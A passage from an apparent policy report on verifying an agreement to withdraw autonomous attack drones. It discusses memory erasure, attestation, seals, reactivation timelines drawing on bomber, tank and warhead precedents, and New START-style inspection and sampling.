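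*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) tested seven such protocols on three Texas Instruments microcontrollers, the small processors found in household devices. A laptop about a metre away acted as the inspector over Bluetooth. The devices erased between 2 and 8 kilobytes. Erasing the most memory the tests allowed on each device took between 1.3 and 31 seconds with each protocol's fastest settings.

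The faster methods gave weaker guarantees. The method that finished in 1.3 seconds guarantees the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory. The method from 2010 covers the whole memory but has no formal security proof. Another method covers the whole memory and has a proof, but its workload grows with the square of the memory size. It took 1.9 seconds to erase 8 kilobytes. If a drone's computer had 32 gigabytes of storage, four million times as much, erasing it would take almost a million years on the same processor, or about a thousand years on one a thousand times faster.

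All these older methods also fail if the device can pass the calculation to another machine, as Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) note in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*. Their own methods remain secure as long as communication with that machine is relatively slow, which the inspectors check by timing a series of quick questions and answers. In the settings that Gil-Pons and colleagues tested, with 71 timed rounds, these methods guarantee that 90 percent of the memory is erased, with at most one chance in a thousand that a device cheats successfully. The remaining tenth is harmless in a device with 8 kilobytes, but in the 32-gigabyte drone it would be 3.2 gigabytes, more than enough to hold a recognition model.

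The 2010 method is probably the most practical for a drone, because inspectors can connect it to their own computer by cable and keep other equipment away. At an assumed 100 megabytes a second, sending 32 gigabytes takes a little over five minutes, so 100 drones would take about nine hours, plus time for the calculations. The inspectors would also have to know about every memory chip in the drone, because the proof covers only the memory they fill. Gil-Pons and colleagues consider physical access too slow for large networks of cheap devices, but it is manageable for 100 drones in two hangars. Inspectors could instead take out the storage chips, shred them and fit new ones. This would also deal with forensic recovery of old data, which the erasure methods do not aim to defeat.

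The 100 drones cannot fly again until the owner loads software, whichever method the inspectors use to erase the memory. Erasure therefore helps only if the inspectors also know what the owner loads.

### Reporting and locking what the drone runs

Remote attestation is a way for a device to report which software it started with. A protected area of the processor holds a secret key. As the device starts, the protected area computes a hash of each program before the program runs and adds it to a chain. If *H* is the hash function, *pᵢ* is the program loaded at step *i* and *mᵢ* is the running result, then

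*mᵢ* = *H*(*mᵢ*₋₁, *H*(*pᵢ*)).

A change to any program changes every later result. The protected area signs the final result together with a fresh random number sent by the inspector, so the owner cannot replay an old report.

*Privaros* (2020) describes a prototype for delivery drones that uses TrustZone, a protected area in Arm processors. The prototype measures the drone's software at start-up and can report the result to an aviation authority, along with a log of the applications it started. *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (2019) goes further and offers proof that a particular program ran, using a formally verified design on a small embedded processor. In tests, the design added little hardware and running time.

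For a treaty, the harder question is who controls the key. These systems generally protect an honest owner against hackers, but under an arms control agreement the owner is the suspected cheat and has unlimited physical access to the drone. *TEE Anchor* (2026) reports that researchers showed in 2025 how someone with physical possession of a machine can defeat chip-based protections of this kind. Machines in guarded data centres are safer, but guards would not protect a drone from tampering by its owner, because they work for the owner.

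A report also goes out of date. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026), which combined a real security chip with a simulated vehicle, found that the interval between checks mattered about as much as the delay in the vehicle's decisions. With weekly reports, an owner would have up to a week to load and use another program. More frequent reports would be difficult for a drone on operations, because its owner would not want it to transmit. Managing the keys for large numbers of small drones may also be difficult, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026).

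Like a matching hash, even perfect attestation shows only that the installed program is the declared one. Suppose the owner in the example replaces version 4.2, which has both modes, with a version 5.0 that it describes as remote-only. Attestation can confirm that every drone runs 5.0, but someone still has to examine 5.0 to check that description, which again raises Altmann's point about intrusive inspections. Mittelsteadt's checkpoint would reduce how much has to be examined.

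The parties could also prevent unapproved software from running. Many devices already run only software that carries the manufacturer's digital signature. Under a joint scheme, the drone would store two public keys, one for the owner and one for the treaty body, in memory that nobody can rewrite. At every start, it would use the keys to check the program's signatures and run it only if both the owner and the treaty body had signed it.

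A treaty body that signs updates without reading them gives little assurance, but reading them would expose code that armed forces want to keep secret. The body would also have to sign updates often, since Tech.eu reports that The Fourth Law's improvements reach the front in months and sometimes in weeks. In a war, the weapon's owner would need permission from a body on which its enemy might have a vote before it could fix a fault. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* identifies a similar danger in data centres and suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action that a verification device can take.

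The locks on nuclear weapons are a partial precedent. According to NSCAI, the United States shared the technology for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised arming, with the Soviet Union in the 1970s. But each government kept control of its own locks and used them against misuse by its own personnel or thieves, without giving a rival a veto over its weapons.

### Sealing the electronics

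A software lock is only as secure as the hardware it runs on, so several proposals put the hardware in a protective enclosure. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) distinguishes enclosures that are hard to open, those that show inspectors signs of tampering, and those that respond to tampering, for instance by deleting a key. Responding usually requires a battery, which is inconvenient for a drone stored for years. The paper suggests exploring an alternative in which the device derives its key from physical measurements of the enclosure. Damaging the enclosure changes the measurements, so the key is lost even if the power was off at the time.

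*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes combining a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that checks how an AI chip is used and can enforce rules on it. Early versions may have to compromise on security, according to the paper. A drone version could contain the circuit that arms the warhead and enable it only on a signed command from a registered control station.

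Sealing would deter tampering less in a drone than in the original data-centre version, where an owner who breaks the seal may ruin an expensive chip that is hard to replace. The sealed part of a drone would be an arming circuit and a small computer, and a state that makes warheads can make another arming circuit. Sealing would therefore deter tampering only if inspectors returned often enough to find broken or missing modules.

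*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that the highest level of assurance, which includes hardware attestation, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". It rates physical inspection as deployable now, though laborious and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful, because greater access for inspectors can often substitute for missing technology. Greater access is also the more promising approach for drones. A treaty body that can open and inspect any drone at short notice relies less on cryptography, but the state must agree to let inspectors in.

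### Copies

Each measure described so far applies to a particular device. A proof of erasure shows that one memory was empty at one time. Inspectors could collect such proofs from all 500 drones and still not know whether a hard drive in a laboratory held a copy of the software. To rule out a surviving copy, they would need to know about every storage device to which anyone might have copied it. Copying leaves the original unchanged, so counting the originals does not show how many copies exist.

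Outside observers are unlikely to fill this gap. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) finds that national technical means can spot large AI facilities but have limited ability to identify violations in software. According to *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), efforts to detect misuse of AI have concentrated on hardware because software spreads easily and evades monitoring.

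Hidden copies are less of a problem for agreements on large AI projects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* deals with projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. A state that hides a copy of a model from such a project still needs a large data centre to run it at scale, so inspectors can account for the chips. But a drone's recognition model can run on a module that costs less than $100, and inspectors could not account for every processor of that kind.

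The methods from that research that apply best here rely on people. The same paper recommends protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work, which need little new technology. It notes that whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices a violation requires and how loyal they are. Running a secret data centre takes a large workforce, but one trusted engineer could keep a copy of a drone program. Interviews might still help establish who had access to the code, especially if the owner has to declare the project that produced it, as the state in the example does.

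Erasure still has some value even if the owner keeps a copy. Restoring autonomous attack then requires loading a file onto each drone instead of changing a setting, and anyone who steals an erased drone does not get a working autonomous mode. Erasure might also become more effective over time, because the stored model has not been trained on vehicles that enter service later.

An agreement could also require the owner to delete its archives while inspectors watch. In the example, this would still not cover the 40 drones that the state exported before the agreement. If those drones run version 4.2, the buyer also has the program, and a buyer that has not joined the agreement can sell a copy or return one to the state without violating it.

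## Estimating how quickly a withdrawn system could return

Copying a program onto a drone may take minutes, but a drone that has spent years in a depot may also need new batteries, a warhead and a replacement for a missing computer. Whether a withdrawal meets Nitze's standard depends on the total time needed to return the drone to service. The best evidence on how long this takes comes from bombers, tanks and nuclear warheads that returned to service, and from how fast factories now build drones.

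### The steps of reactivation

A withdrawn drone returns to service in seven steps:

1. Depot staff unpack the drone, check it for damage and move it to a workshop.
2. Technicians replace the parts that age in storage. Batteries lose capacity, rubber seals and fuel lines crack, and the propellant in a launch rocket, if the drone uses one, becomes less reliable.
3. They refit anything the agreement required the owner to remove, such as the computer and sensor.
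4. They load the target-selection program, along with current maps and target libraries.
5. They test the drone on the ground, and perhaps in flight, and repair what fails.
6. Crews learn or relearn how to launch it.
7. Munitions units supply warheads and fuel, and the drone moves to its launch site.

Several steps can overlap, since one team can test the first drones while another unpacks the last. The slowest step therefore limits how quickly the system can return, and which step is slowest depends on how the owner withdrew the drones.

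| Method of withdrawal | What limits the pace | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Storing complete drones | Replacing aged parts, or testing if the drones were stored only briefly | Nothing else is missing |
| Removing warheads | Munitions | Fitting a warhead is quick, but the owner needs 400 of them |
| Removing computers and sensors | Refitting | Each drone takes hours of skilled work and a new set of electronics |
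| Removing only the autonomous software | Loading and testing software | The drones are otherwise complete, and crews may still be flying them |
| Destroying airframes | Building new drones | The owner has nothing left to take out of storage |

Crew training is unlikely to be the slowest step. A remotely operated drone needs a pilot for each flight, while an autonomous one needs only people who can launch it and set its search area. If the state in the invented example keeps 100 drones of the same type in service, it also keeps the instructors.

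### Bombers from the desert

The US Air Force has returned two B-52H bombers to service from its aircraft storage site in the Arizona desert. One, nicknamed Ghost Rider, had been there for almost seven years in the most protective grade of storage. Steele reports in *Resurrection of the Ghost Rider* that its tyres and main fuel lines had rotted anyway. Mechanics replaced the fuel lines and fuel bladders, ran all eight engines and tested the steering on the runway. This took a little over 70 days, though the Air Force had expected 90. The bomber flew to Louisiana on 13 February 2015, but it had no navigation equipment and was far from ready for a mission.

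Ghost Rider reached the depot in Oklahoma for its full overhaul ten months later. Parker, in *‘Ghost Rider’ in the sky*, reports that the overhaul took 272 days and that the restoration took about 45,000 hours of labour. Pilots made six test flights, and the maintenance director said the bomber seemed to come back with "two or three different things wrong" every time. It rejoined the fleet in September 2016, 19 months after leaving the desert.

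A state in a hurry could take less than 19 months. The bomber needed only about 7,000 hours of work beyond the routine overhaul every B-52 gets, and the ten months between the two stages probably reflect peacetime scheduling more than technical need. The 70 days are a better guide to the minimum for an aircraft of this size, though that work only made the bomber able to fly.

The other bomber, Wise Guy, retired in August 2008 and took longer to return. Mechanics needed three months to make it fit to leave the desert in May 2019, and it reached its old base in North Dakota on 9 March 2021. A maintainer told Wilson (2021), in *Wise Guy Returns to Service*, that the time needed depended on the budget and how much maintenance the aircraft required. He expected another 21 days before it was back on line. Missing and dismantled parts also slowed the work. The ejection seat repair parts arrived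 more or less in a five-gallon bucket, according to a maintainer in The Aviationist's *“Wise Guy” is Back!* (2020). The defence publisher Janes puts the effort at 550 people and about $30 million.

Reversing a treaty conversion looks much cheaper. In 2024 the Air Force estimated that restoring nuclear capability to some of its B-52s would cost $4.5 million (Albon, 2024, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*). The United States had converted 30 B-52s under New START. After the treaty expired in February 2026, the command in charge of the bombers said it was ready to convert them back. The work consists of fairly small changes to wiring, interconnection boxes and the switches for nuclear codes, according to the Italian newspaper il Giornale (*Gli Usa rialzano lo scudo atomico*). The Bulgarian site Dir.bg reported in *САЩ обмислят пълна ядрена способност на всички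 B-52* that Congress had allowed the change but set no deadline, and that the government had not decided whether to make it.

The converted bombers had never stopped flying, so their fuel lines had not rotted in desert storage and their crews had stayed in practice. For the same reasons, the 100 drones still in service in the invented example could return to autonomous attack well before any drone in a depot, even if inspectors had watched technicians remove the software.

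### Tanks from Russian depots

Russia's use of its Soviet-era tanks in Ukraine is the largest recent reactivation of stored weapons. Investigators used satellite images to count the tanks at open-air storage bases, and the analysis site Re: Russia published the totals in *Armada Sunset* (2025). The last column is derived from these totals.

| End of year | Tanks in storage | Fall during the year |
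|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7,342 | |
| 2022 | 6,870 | 472 |
| 2023 | 4,666 | 2,204 |
| 2024 | 3,517 | 1,149 |

The number of tanks leaving Russian depots peaked in the second year of the war, probably in part because Russia began with about 2,700 tanks ready for use and drew on those first. It took the newest and best-preserved tanks out of storage early on, and many of them needed only minor repairs. By 2024 it was left with older and more damaged ones, and the capacity of its repair plants limited the pace. These figures count tanks that left depots, not tanks that reached the front, and Russia probably stripped some of the tanks it removed for parts.

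UNITED24 Media's *Satellite images of Russia's strategic Omsk base show alarming trend* reports an even sharper slowdown, with only 342 tanks leaving storage between February 2024 and February 2025. That is hard to reconcile with Re: Russia's figure for 2024, but both figures indicate that the tanks that are easiest to restore are running out. *Bas för bas* (2025), by the Swedish broadcaster SVT, reports an analysis in which two Ukrainian groups judged only about 1,200 of the 4,700 tanks left in depots and repair plants worth refurbishing. Restoring the others would cost more than building new tanks.

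In June 2026 the analyst known as Jompy counted 2,088 Russian tanks still in storage but estimated that about 851 were usable after allowing for decay and missing parts, according to Defence Blog's *Satellite imagery suggests Russia's tank reserve is nearly gone* (2026). A count of stored weapons can therefore greatly overstate how many an owner could bring back. This would matter less for 400 drones of one model and similar age than for tanks from several generations, unless the owner had been taking parts from the stored drones to keep others flying.

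Some of the depots are filling up again. A base in Buy had gone from more than 760 tanks to 102, but an image from 4 October 2026 appears to show 57 new T-90M tanks there, according to UA.News' *Russia has begun returning tanks to rear storage bases*. The analyst who identified them thinks Russia is holding back its best tanks until it can protect them from drones. At another base, in Topchikha, an image from 4 December showed up to 300 tanks and infantry fighting vehicles, the Ukrainian magazine Focus reported. A new T-90M should need far less work than a Soviet tank that has stood outdoors for decades, so the number of weapons in a depot is a poor guide to reactivation time without their age.

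### A production line that had lapsed

A missing part can delay a system's return by far more than the hours needed to install it if nobody still knows how to make it. The United States had this problem with the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear weapons, began a programme to refurbish the W76 that required a material called Fogbank. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the auditors who work for the US Congress, explains that NNSA could not simply make more because it had kept few records of how Fogbank was made in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who understood the process had retired or left. The plant had also stopped working in the 1990s, and only a small pilot facility had survived its dismantling.

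NNSA recognised the problem from the start and planned to build a new plant early, practise in the pilot facility and look for a substitute material. The new plant opened about a year late, NNSA did not use the pilot facility as planned, and work on the substitute came late. The first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was ready in September 2008, and NNSA spent $69 million on the Fogbank problem. GAO blames poor management for much of this, so the loss of skills does not explain the whole year's delay. The seven years the programme had allowed to produce the first warhead give a better idea of how slow such work can be.

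The same report describes a shortcut, which is to reuse material from dismantled weapons. To refurbish another weapon, the B61 bomb, NNSA needed a plastic that it no longer made, and it tried and failed to develop an alternative. It eventually recovered enough of the original plastic from other B61 bombs that it was dismantling. Parts saved from cut-up drones would offer the same shortcut.

Drones are less exposed to this problem than warheads because many of their parts are commercial. Engineers who keep the source code and training data also have most of the record that NNSA lacked. The bottleneck might instead be a military sensor from a single supplier or a discontinued chip.

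### Why new production can matter more than old stock

Stored tanks were valuable to Russia because it builds new ones slowly. Re: Russia estimates that Russian industry built about 200 new tanks and refurbished 1,000 to 1,200 old ones in 2023. At 200 a year, replacing the 7,342 tanks in storage before the war would take about 37 years.

Small drones are at the opposite extreme. In June 2026, Russia's first deputy prime minister said that Russian manufacturers could build more than 15,000 first-person-view drones a day, according to *Rémületes hírt közölt Oroszország* (2026) in the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság. In 2023 they had needed a month to build that many. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports the Ukrainian president's claim about drones of all kinds, along with his target of 20 million a year. Independent analysts cited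 in TechRadar's *'More than any other country in the world'* (2026) expect 5 or 6 million in 2026. Both governments have reasons to exaggerate, but even 5 million a year is about 13,700 a day, a rate at which Ukraine would build 400 drones in about 42 minutes.

Most of these are much smaller than the 120-kilogram drones in the invented example. Russia's Geran drones, which strike targets far behind the front, are a closer comparison. In August 2026, Ukrainian military intelligence estimated that Russia was making about 2,800 propeller-driven Geran-2s and about 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4s and Geran-5s a month, according to UNN's *Production of jet-powered "Shaheds" in Russia* (2026). By October, its estimate for monthly drone production was 10,000, presumably including other types, according to NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* (2026). This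 fits with Russia's 2026 order for more than 100,000 long-range drones, reported in Katola's *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (2026).

A factory making 2,800 drones a month would replace the example's 400 in a little over four days. Reviving stored drones at the same pace would take 78 teams working around the clock, assuming each drone takes a team 20 hours. Russia holds about 10,000 piston-engined strike drones, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled*. If they were destroyed, Russia could replace them in less than four months at the August rate for Geran-2s, whereas replacing the tanks it had in storage in 2021 would have taken decades.

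A country at peace would make far fewer drones than Russia or Ukraine does now, but their wartime growth gives some indication of how fast it could increase production. Russia's output of first-person-view drones grew about thirtyfold in three years, or roughly threefold a year. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026* (2026) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry received almost 3.7 times as many drones in 2026 as in the same period of 2025. A new type takes longer. UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000* reports that Russia needed about two and a half years to go from testing jet drones to making 3,000 a month, and UNN adds that it probably did so partly by shifting capacity from older models. A country bringing back a withdrawn drone, though, would already have the drawings and test results.

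A state without a suitable factory might buy drones abroad. In July 2026 Ukraine issued its first export licence for finished combat drones, and the Pentagon has ordered another 1,320 attack drones from one Ukrainian company, according to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). That order is more than three times the size of the withdrawal in the example.

### Estimating the time for 400 drones

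Suppose that the state in the example has ten teams and wants all 400 withdrawn drones back. If each drone takes *h* hours of work and the teams work without pause, the job takes

*t* = 400 × *h* / 10 hours.

Reloading software at 2 hours per drone takes 80 hours, a little over three days. Refitting a removed computer at 20 hours per drone takes 800 hours, or about 33 days. If the state destroyed the drones and its factory can make 200 a month, replacing them takes two months. In the table, only one assumption changes at a time, and a month is 30 days.

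| Assumption | Reloading software | Refitting computers | Replacing destroyed drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3.3 days | 33 days | 60 days |
| Teams work 8 hours a day | 10 days | 100 days | 60 days |
| 40 teams instead of 10 | 0.8 days | 8 days | 60 days |
| 30 spare computers, then 50 new ones a month | 3.3 days | 222 days | 60 days |
| Factory makes 1,000 drones a month | 3.3 days | 33 days | 12 days |
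| Factory needs six months to reopen | 3.3 days | 33 days | 240 days |
| State needs only 200 of the 400 | 1.7 days | 17 days | 30 days |

The neighbour should put little trust in estimates that depend on labour, because the owner could borrow technicians from other units or run night shifts unnoticed. The supply of parts is a firmer limit. With only 50 new computers arriving each month, refitting takes more than seven months however many teams are available, unless the owner has stockpiled computers in advance.

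Aged parts could slow even the quickest route. If the stored drones need new batteries that take 90 days to arrive (another assumption), the state needs about three months instead of three days. Keeping fresh batteries in stock would remove that delay for little money, so the neighbour can rely on the delay only if the agreement also limits spare batteries.

Replacement time depends most on the condition of the factory, and ranges from 12 to 240 days in the table. A small factory that started at 20 drones a month and tripled its output over a year, as Russian and Ukrainian industry roughly did, would need about 11 months to build 400. A single factory might expand faster than a whole industry, especially if it had spare machines.

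The table leaves out testing. The Air Force had to find every fault in Ghost Rider because it was restoring a single bomber that would carry a crew. An owner of cheap single-use drones can test a sample and accept some failures. If a tenth of the drones failed, the owner would have to prepare about 11 percent more to get the same number of working ones, which would usually be quicker than testing every drone.

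The last row of the table may be the most realistic. If the neighbour could fend off 50 drones but not 300, the state needs only 200 more, because it already has 100 in service. It can also use several routes at once. Ten teams refitting computers produce 12 drones a day and the factory produces almost 7, so the state would have the 200 in about 11 days.

If the neighbour takes 30 days to detect the return and 60 to respond, reactivation has to take at least 90 days. None of the starting cases takes that long, including destruction. Software that takes three days to reload could be back on every drone between two monthly inspections. If all 400 drones were destroyed and the state needed 200 replacements, its factory would have to be unable to make more than about 66 a month. The limit would have to apply to the factory's capacity, meaning the machines, tooling and stocks of parts that determine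 how many drones it could make, because a state that had decided to break the agreement would ignore a cap on actual production.

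## Inspecting withdrawn systems and watching for reactivation

A state that needs two months to respond if its neighbour returns drones to service has to detect the change early, so it must know what happens inside the depots as well as outside them. The closest precedent is New START, the expired treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Each side's inspectors examined weapons that the other had stored, converted or destroyed, and the two governments disagreed about how the United States had converted some of its weapons.

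### How New START followed weapons out of service

According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, a country notified the other side when it started to convert or destroy a weapon, naming the procedure, and again when it finished. Inspectors then had 30 days to check a converted weapon, and a submarine with converted launch tubes had to be available at its base during that period. The one-time exhibition of the first conversion showed inspectors which features to look for in later ones. The remains of destroyed bombers and missiles generally stayed in view of satellites for 60 days.

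Each side's inspectors could also return later, for up to eight inspections a year at places that held non-deployed, converted or eliminated arms, such as depots, repair plants and former bases. They could inspect the same place no more than twice a year. They could make another ten inspections a year at active bases. Where nuclear bombers shared a base with converted ones, they could pick two of the converted aircraft and check that nobody had changed them back.

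Every missile and bomber carried a unique identifier, which inspectors could read and compare with a shared database. The owner reported most changes within five days and replaced the whole database every six months. Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year, according to *New START at a Glance*, a summary by the Arms Control Association, an American research group. The association reported that by February 2018, seven years after the treaty took effect, the two sides had made 252 inspections and exchanged more than 14,700 notifications. That is nearly six notifications a day and 36 inspections a year, so both sides used their full quotas. Each side got most of its information from the notifications and used the inspections to check it.

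Short notice made these tests useful. Once the inspectors named a site, the host had an hour to stop weapons, and any container large enough to hold one, from leaving it. The host then gave the inspectors a site diagram and written figures for the weapons there. It could cover warheads to protect secrets, as long as the inspectors had seen the covers beforehand and could still count the warheads underneath.

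A drone agreement could copy nearly all of this, but the freeze on movement would be much more disruptive. Few vehicles can carry an intercontinental missile, so a missile base can keep most of its traffic moving. The drones in the invented example are 2.4 metres long and would fit in a van with their wings off, so the host would have to keep almost every vehicle from leaving.

New START also saved inspectors' time by requiring an owner destroying solid-fuel missiles to let the remains pile up twice a year, so that the other side could see at least half of the year's total in two visits. If the state in the example cut up its 400 drones one depot at a time and left each pile until inspectors arrived, four visits would cover all of them.

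### The dispute over 56 launch tubes and 41 bombers

Both sides had until 5 February 2018 to come down to 800 launchers and heavy bombers, a total that included empty launchers. The United States reported exactly 800. Russia's foreign ministry objected that the Americans had got there partly by converting 56 launch tubes for Trident submarine missiles and 41 B-52H bombers in ways Russia could not check. "We cannot verify that," the ministry said of the American figures in October, according to the Russian state news agency TASS (2018). If all 97 had still counted, the United States would have had 897, well over the limit. (Russia's figure of 41 bombers is higher than the 30 conversions that news reports gave when the treaty expired, possibly because it included aircraft in storage.)

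The 56 tubes were on 14 submarines, four on each. The Americans removed parts needed for a launch, including the gas generators that push the missile out, and fixed a steel closure over the top of each tube. *A ReSTART for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (Vaddi and Acton, 2020), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes two Russian complaints. Russia believed that the Americans could easily remove the closures. The closures also kept inspectors from looking into the tubes, and the United States would not let them confirm that the parts were gone.

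American technicians cut the bombers' circuits for arming nuclear weapons and removed the switches used to prepare those weapons. They left the attachment points under the wings because the aircraft also needed them for conventional weapons. Russia said it could not verify that a bomber converted this way was unable to launch nuclear cruise missiles. It asked the United States to keep the converted bombers at bases with no nuclear facilities, but Washington refused.

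Both governments could point to the treaty's text. It required a converted weapon to be "incapable" of nuclear use, in a way the other side could confirm. This rule seems at first to favour Russia, because a full-sized tube that could take a missile again after some refitting looks much like an empty launcher, and empty launchers counted towards the limit of 800.

The treaty's list of procedures weakens the Russian case. An owner could shorten or narrow a tube until no missile would fit, or leave the tube alone and remove launch equipment. The Federation of American Scientists points out in *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty* that the treaty did not require irreversibility, and adds that Washington insisted it had followed rules Russia had agreed to. Russian inspectors could also return to check the tubes for as long as the treaty lasted.

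The list answers the complaint about reversibility, because Russia had accepted a method that leaves a usable tube, but it does not answer the complaint about confirmation. Removing a part is a reasonable way to disable a weapon only if the other side is allowed to inspect the gap, and the United States had covered the gap with steel. Vaddi and Acton believe the United States acted in good faith but expect that it would have raised the same objections if Russia had done this.

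Earlier, when the United States converted four Trident submarines to carry cruise missiles, it made the tubes both shorter and narrower, and Russia acknowledged that they could no longer launch Tridents. Vaddi and Acton would make this method the standard in any future treaty and give inspectors the right to look down into the tubes.

Vaddi and Acton could not offer an equivalent for the B-52H, and they read Russia's request for separate bases as a tacit admission that no technical solution existed. Separate basing can partly make up for this, because satellite images show which airfield a bomber uses but not whether its circuits have been cut. Russia had accepted converted B-1B bombers as non-nuclear partly because they were based apart from the nuclear ones. Vaddi and Acton would let the existing B-52H conversions stand. In return, each converted bomber would have a unique identifier, and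 its owner would report when it left the country or joined a major exercise.

Negotiators can avoid much of this trouble by replacing "incapable" with a test, so that the parties don't argue later about whether the word means for a day or for good. For the drones in the example, the treaty could say that a drone stops counting once inspectors have opened its computer bay, found it empty and photographed the resin that fills the connector. It could also require the parties to try the procedure on a sample drone before they sign, and to show that restoring the drone takes a certain number of hours.

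The text should also settle what happens while the two sides disagree about a conversion. New START let an owner keep using a disputed procedure, so the United States had little reason to change its method. If a weapon instead counted until the other side accepted its conversion, a hostile neighbour could withhold acceptance forever. A fair compromise would be to count the drone until inspectors had carried out the agreed test, but to stop counting it if they did not come within 30 days.

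### Seals, tags and cameras in a depot

Suppose the owner has removed the computers and sensors from its 400 drones and stored 100 at each of four sites. On their first visit, inspectors would check each drone's serial number against the declaration, look into every bay, tag the airframe and seal the hatch. If each drone took ten minutes, this would take about 67 person-hours, or two working days for a team of four.

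A seal is a numbered fastening that nobody can open and close again without leaving a trace. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses seals and cameras on nuclear material so that its inspectors do not have to remeasure everything on each visit. In a drone depot, inspectors could check all the seals and then open only a sample of the hatches.

| Measure | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
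| Counting | How many airframes are in the shed | A drone that the owner has restored or swapped for an empty shell |
| Tag | That this is the airframe in the declaration | Parts that the owner has added since |
| Seal on the hatch | That nobody has opened this hatch since the last visit | A second way into the bay, such as a panel cut in the fuselage |
| Camera on the door | When anything large went in or out | Work done inside the shed, and anything that happens while the camera is off |
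| Looking into the bay | That the computer is still missing | A computer that the owner keeps in a crate next door |

Seals and cameras work best together, because an owner would have to break a seal to restore a drone inside its storage shed and pass a camera to take it elsewhere. Neither would reveal a spare computer kept nearby, so inspectors would also need to search the buildings around the shed, and the parties would need to agree on a limit on spare computers.

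A maintenance allowance like the CFE Treaty's would create a loophole, because 40 of the 400 drones could be away for repair at any time without notice. An owner could hide 20 restored drones among those 40, and inspectors who chose their sample from the drones in the sheds would never find one. Inspectors should draw the sample from the full list of serial numbers before they arrive, and require the owner to produce any missing drone within a day. Requiring the owner to repair drones at the depot, in view of the camera, would be simpler still.

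Gubrud and Altmann list tamper-proof monitoring and tagging devices among the established tools of arms control. They assume that states that had already joined a ban would accept such devices if everyone knew how they worked, if they revealed little and if they were not too expensive. Governments have since been wary of sharing software, but a camera pointed at a warehouse door reveals much less than source code, so it is one of the easier measures to request.

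Cameras that transmit their pictures also help when inspectors cannot travel. Russia and the United States each made only 2 of their 18 permitted inspections in 2020 because of Covid-19, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. A state could use such a gap to restore its drones. An owner can still cut a camera's power, so the agreement should let inspectors visit immediately after any unexplained interruption and count every drone.

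### Signs outside the depot

New START made some activities easier to see from space. Each side had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left its factory, so that the other could point a satellite at the gate. If a side kept the vehicle from a destroyed mobile launcher at a declared site, it had to paint that vehicle differently from those still in service.

Drones are much harder to monitor by satellite than tanks. Analysts could count Russia's stored tanks because the tanks stood in open fields. Assuming one lorry carries 20 crated drones, 20 lorries could empty all four depots, with one leaving each site every night for five nights. Satellite images might not show this, and an analyst who spotted it could easily mistake it for an ordinary delivery.

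Purchases of parts may be more revealing, because restoring 400 drones takes 400 computers, 400 sensors and perhaps as many batteries and warheads, while the permitted 100 need only occasional replacements. If the agreement required each state to declare how many of these parts it bought, a neighbour with good intelligence on the suppliers could look for orders far above the declared number. An owner that hoarded parts slowly over several years would be much harder to catch.

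People can also reveal reactivation work. Gubrud and Altmann want national laws that make soldiers and citizens responsible for reporting violations and refusing to take part in them. They also want an independent organisation to monitor compliance, modelled on the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor. Campaigners run the Monitor, which in practice serves as the verification body for the two treaties on those weapons. Outsiders can do some of this work, as the people who counted Russian tanks in commercial satellite images have shown.

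Large-scale testing is probably the most visible sign of reactivation, and Gubrud and Altmann expect it to be especially hard to hide once a treaty has made it a clear violation. A trial of many drones has to happen outdoors, and it needs a large range, target vehicles or decoys, closed airspace, and crews to recover the wreckage.

The state in the example tested its drones' autonomous mode before the agreement, so it would need only a few check flights to restore them. Testing 5 percent of the 400 would take 20 flights, which the state could hide among legitimate exercises by the 100 drones still in service. Testing becomes a better warning sign as years pass, because using the old program against new vehicles and jammers without trials would be a considerable risk.

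A neighbour could also monitor the range for radio signals. A remotely operated drone normally sends video to its pilot and receives commands back, so a drone that hits a moving target without any radio traffic might be autonomous. The owner could fake a signal, though, and some remotely operated drones receive their commands through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them and emits no radio signal.

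New START required each side to broadcast telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits in flight, during its missile tests. According to the Arms Control Association, the two sides also exchanged recordings and other information on up to five tests each per year. The parties to a drone agreement could likewise announce live tests of any listed type and let observers attend some of them. An unannounced test would then be a violation in itself, and the other parties would not have to prove what software the drones were running.

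### How many drones to examine

Inspectors will rarely have time to open all 400 hatches. Suppose that the owner has secretly reactivated 20 drones and the inspectors examine 50, chosen at random. If C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, they miss all 20 only when the whole sample comes from the other 380. The chance that the sample includes at least one reactivated drone is

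*P* = 1 − C(380, 50) / C(400, 50) ≈ 94 percent.

On average, the sample contains two or three of them.

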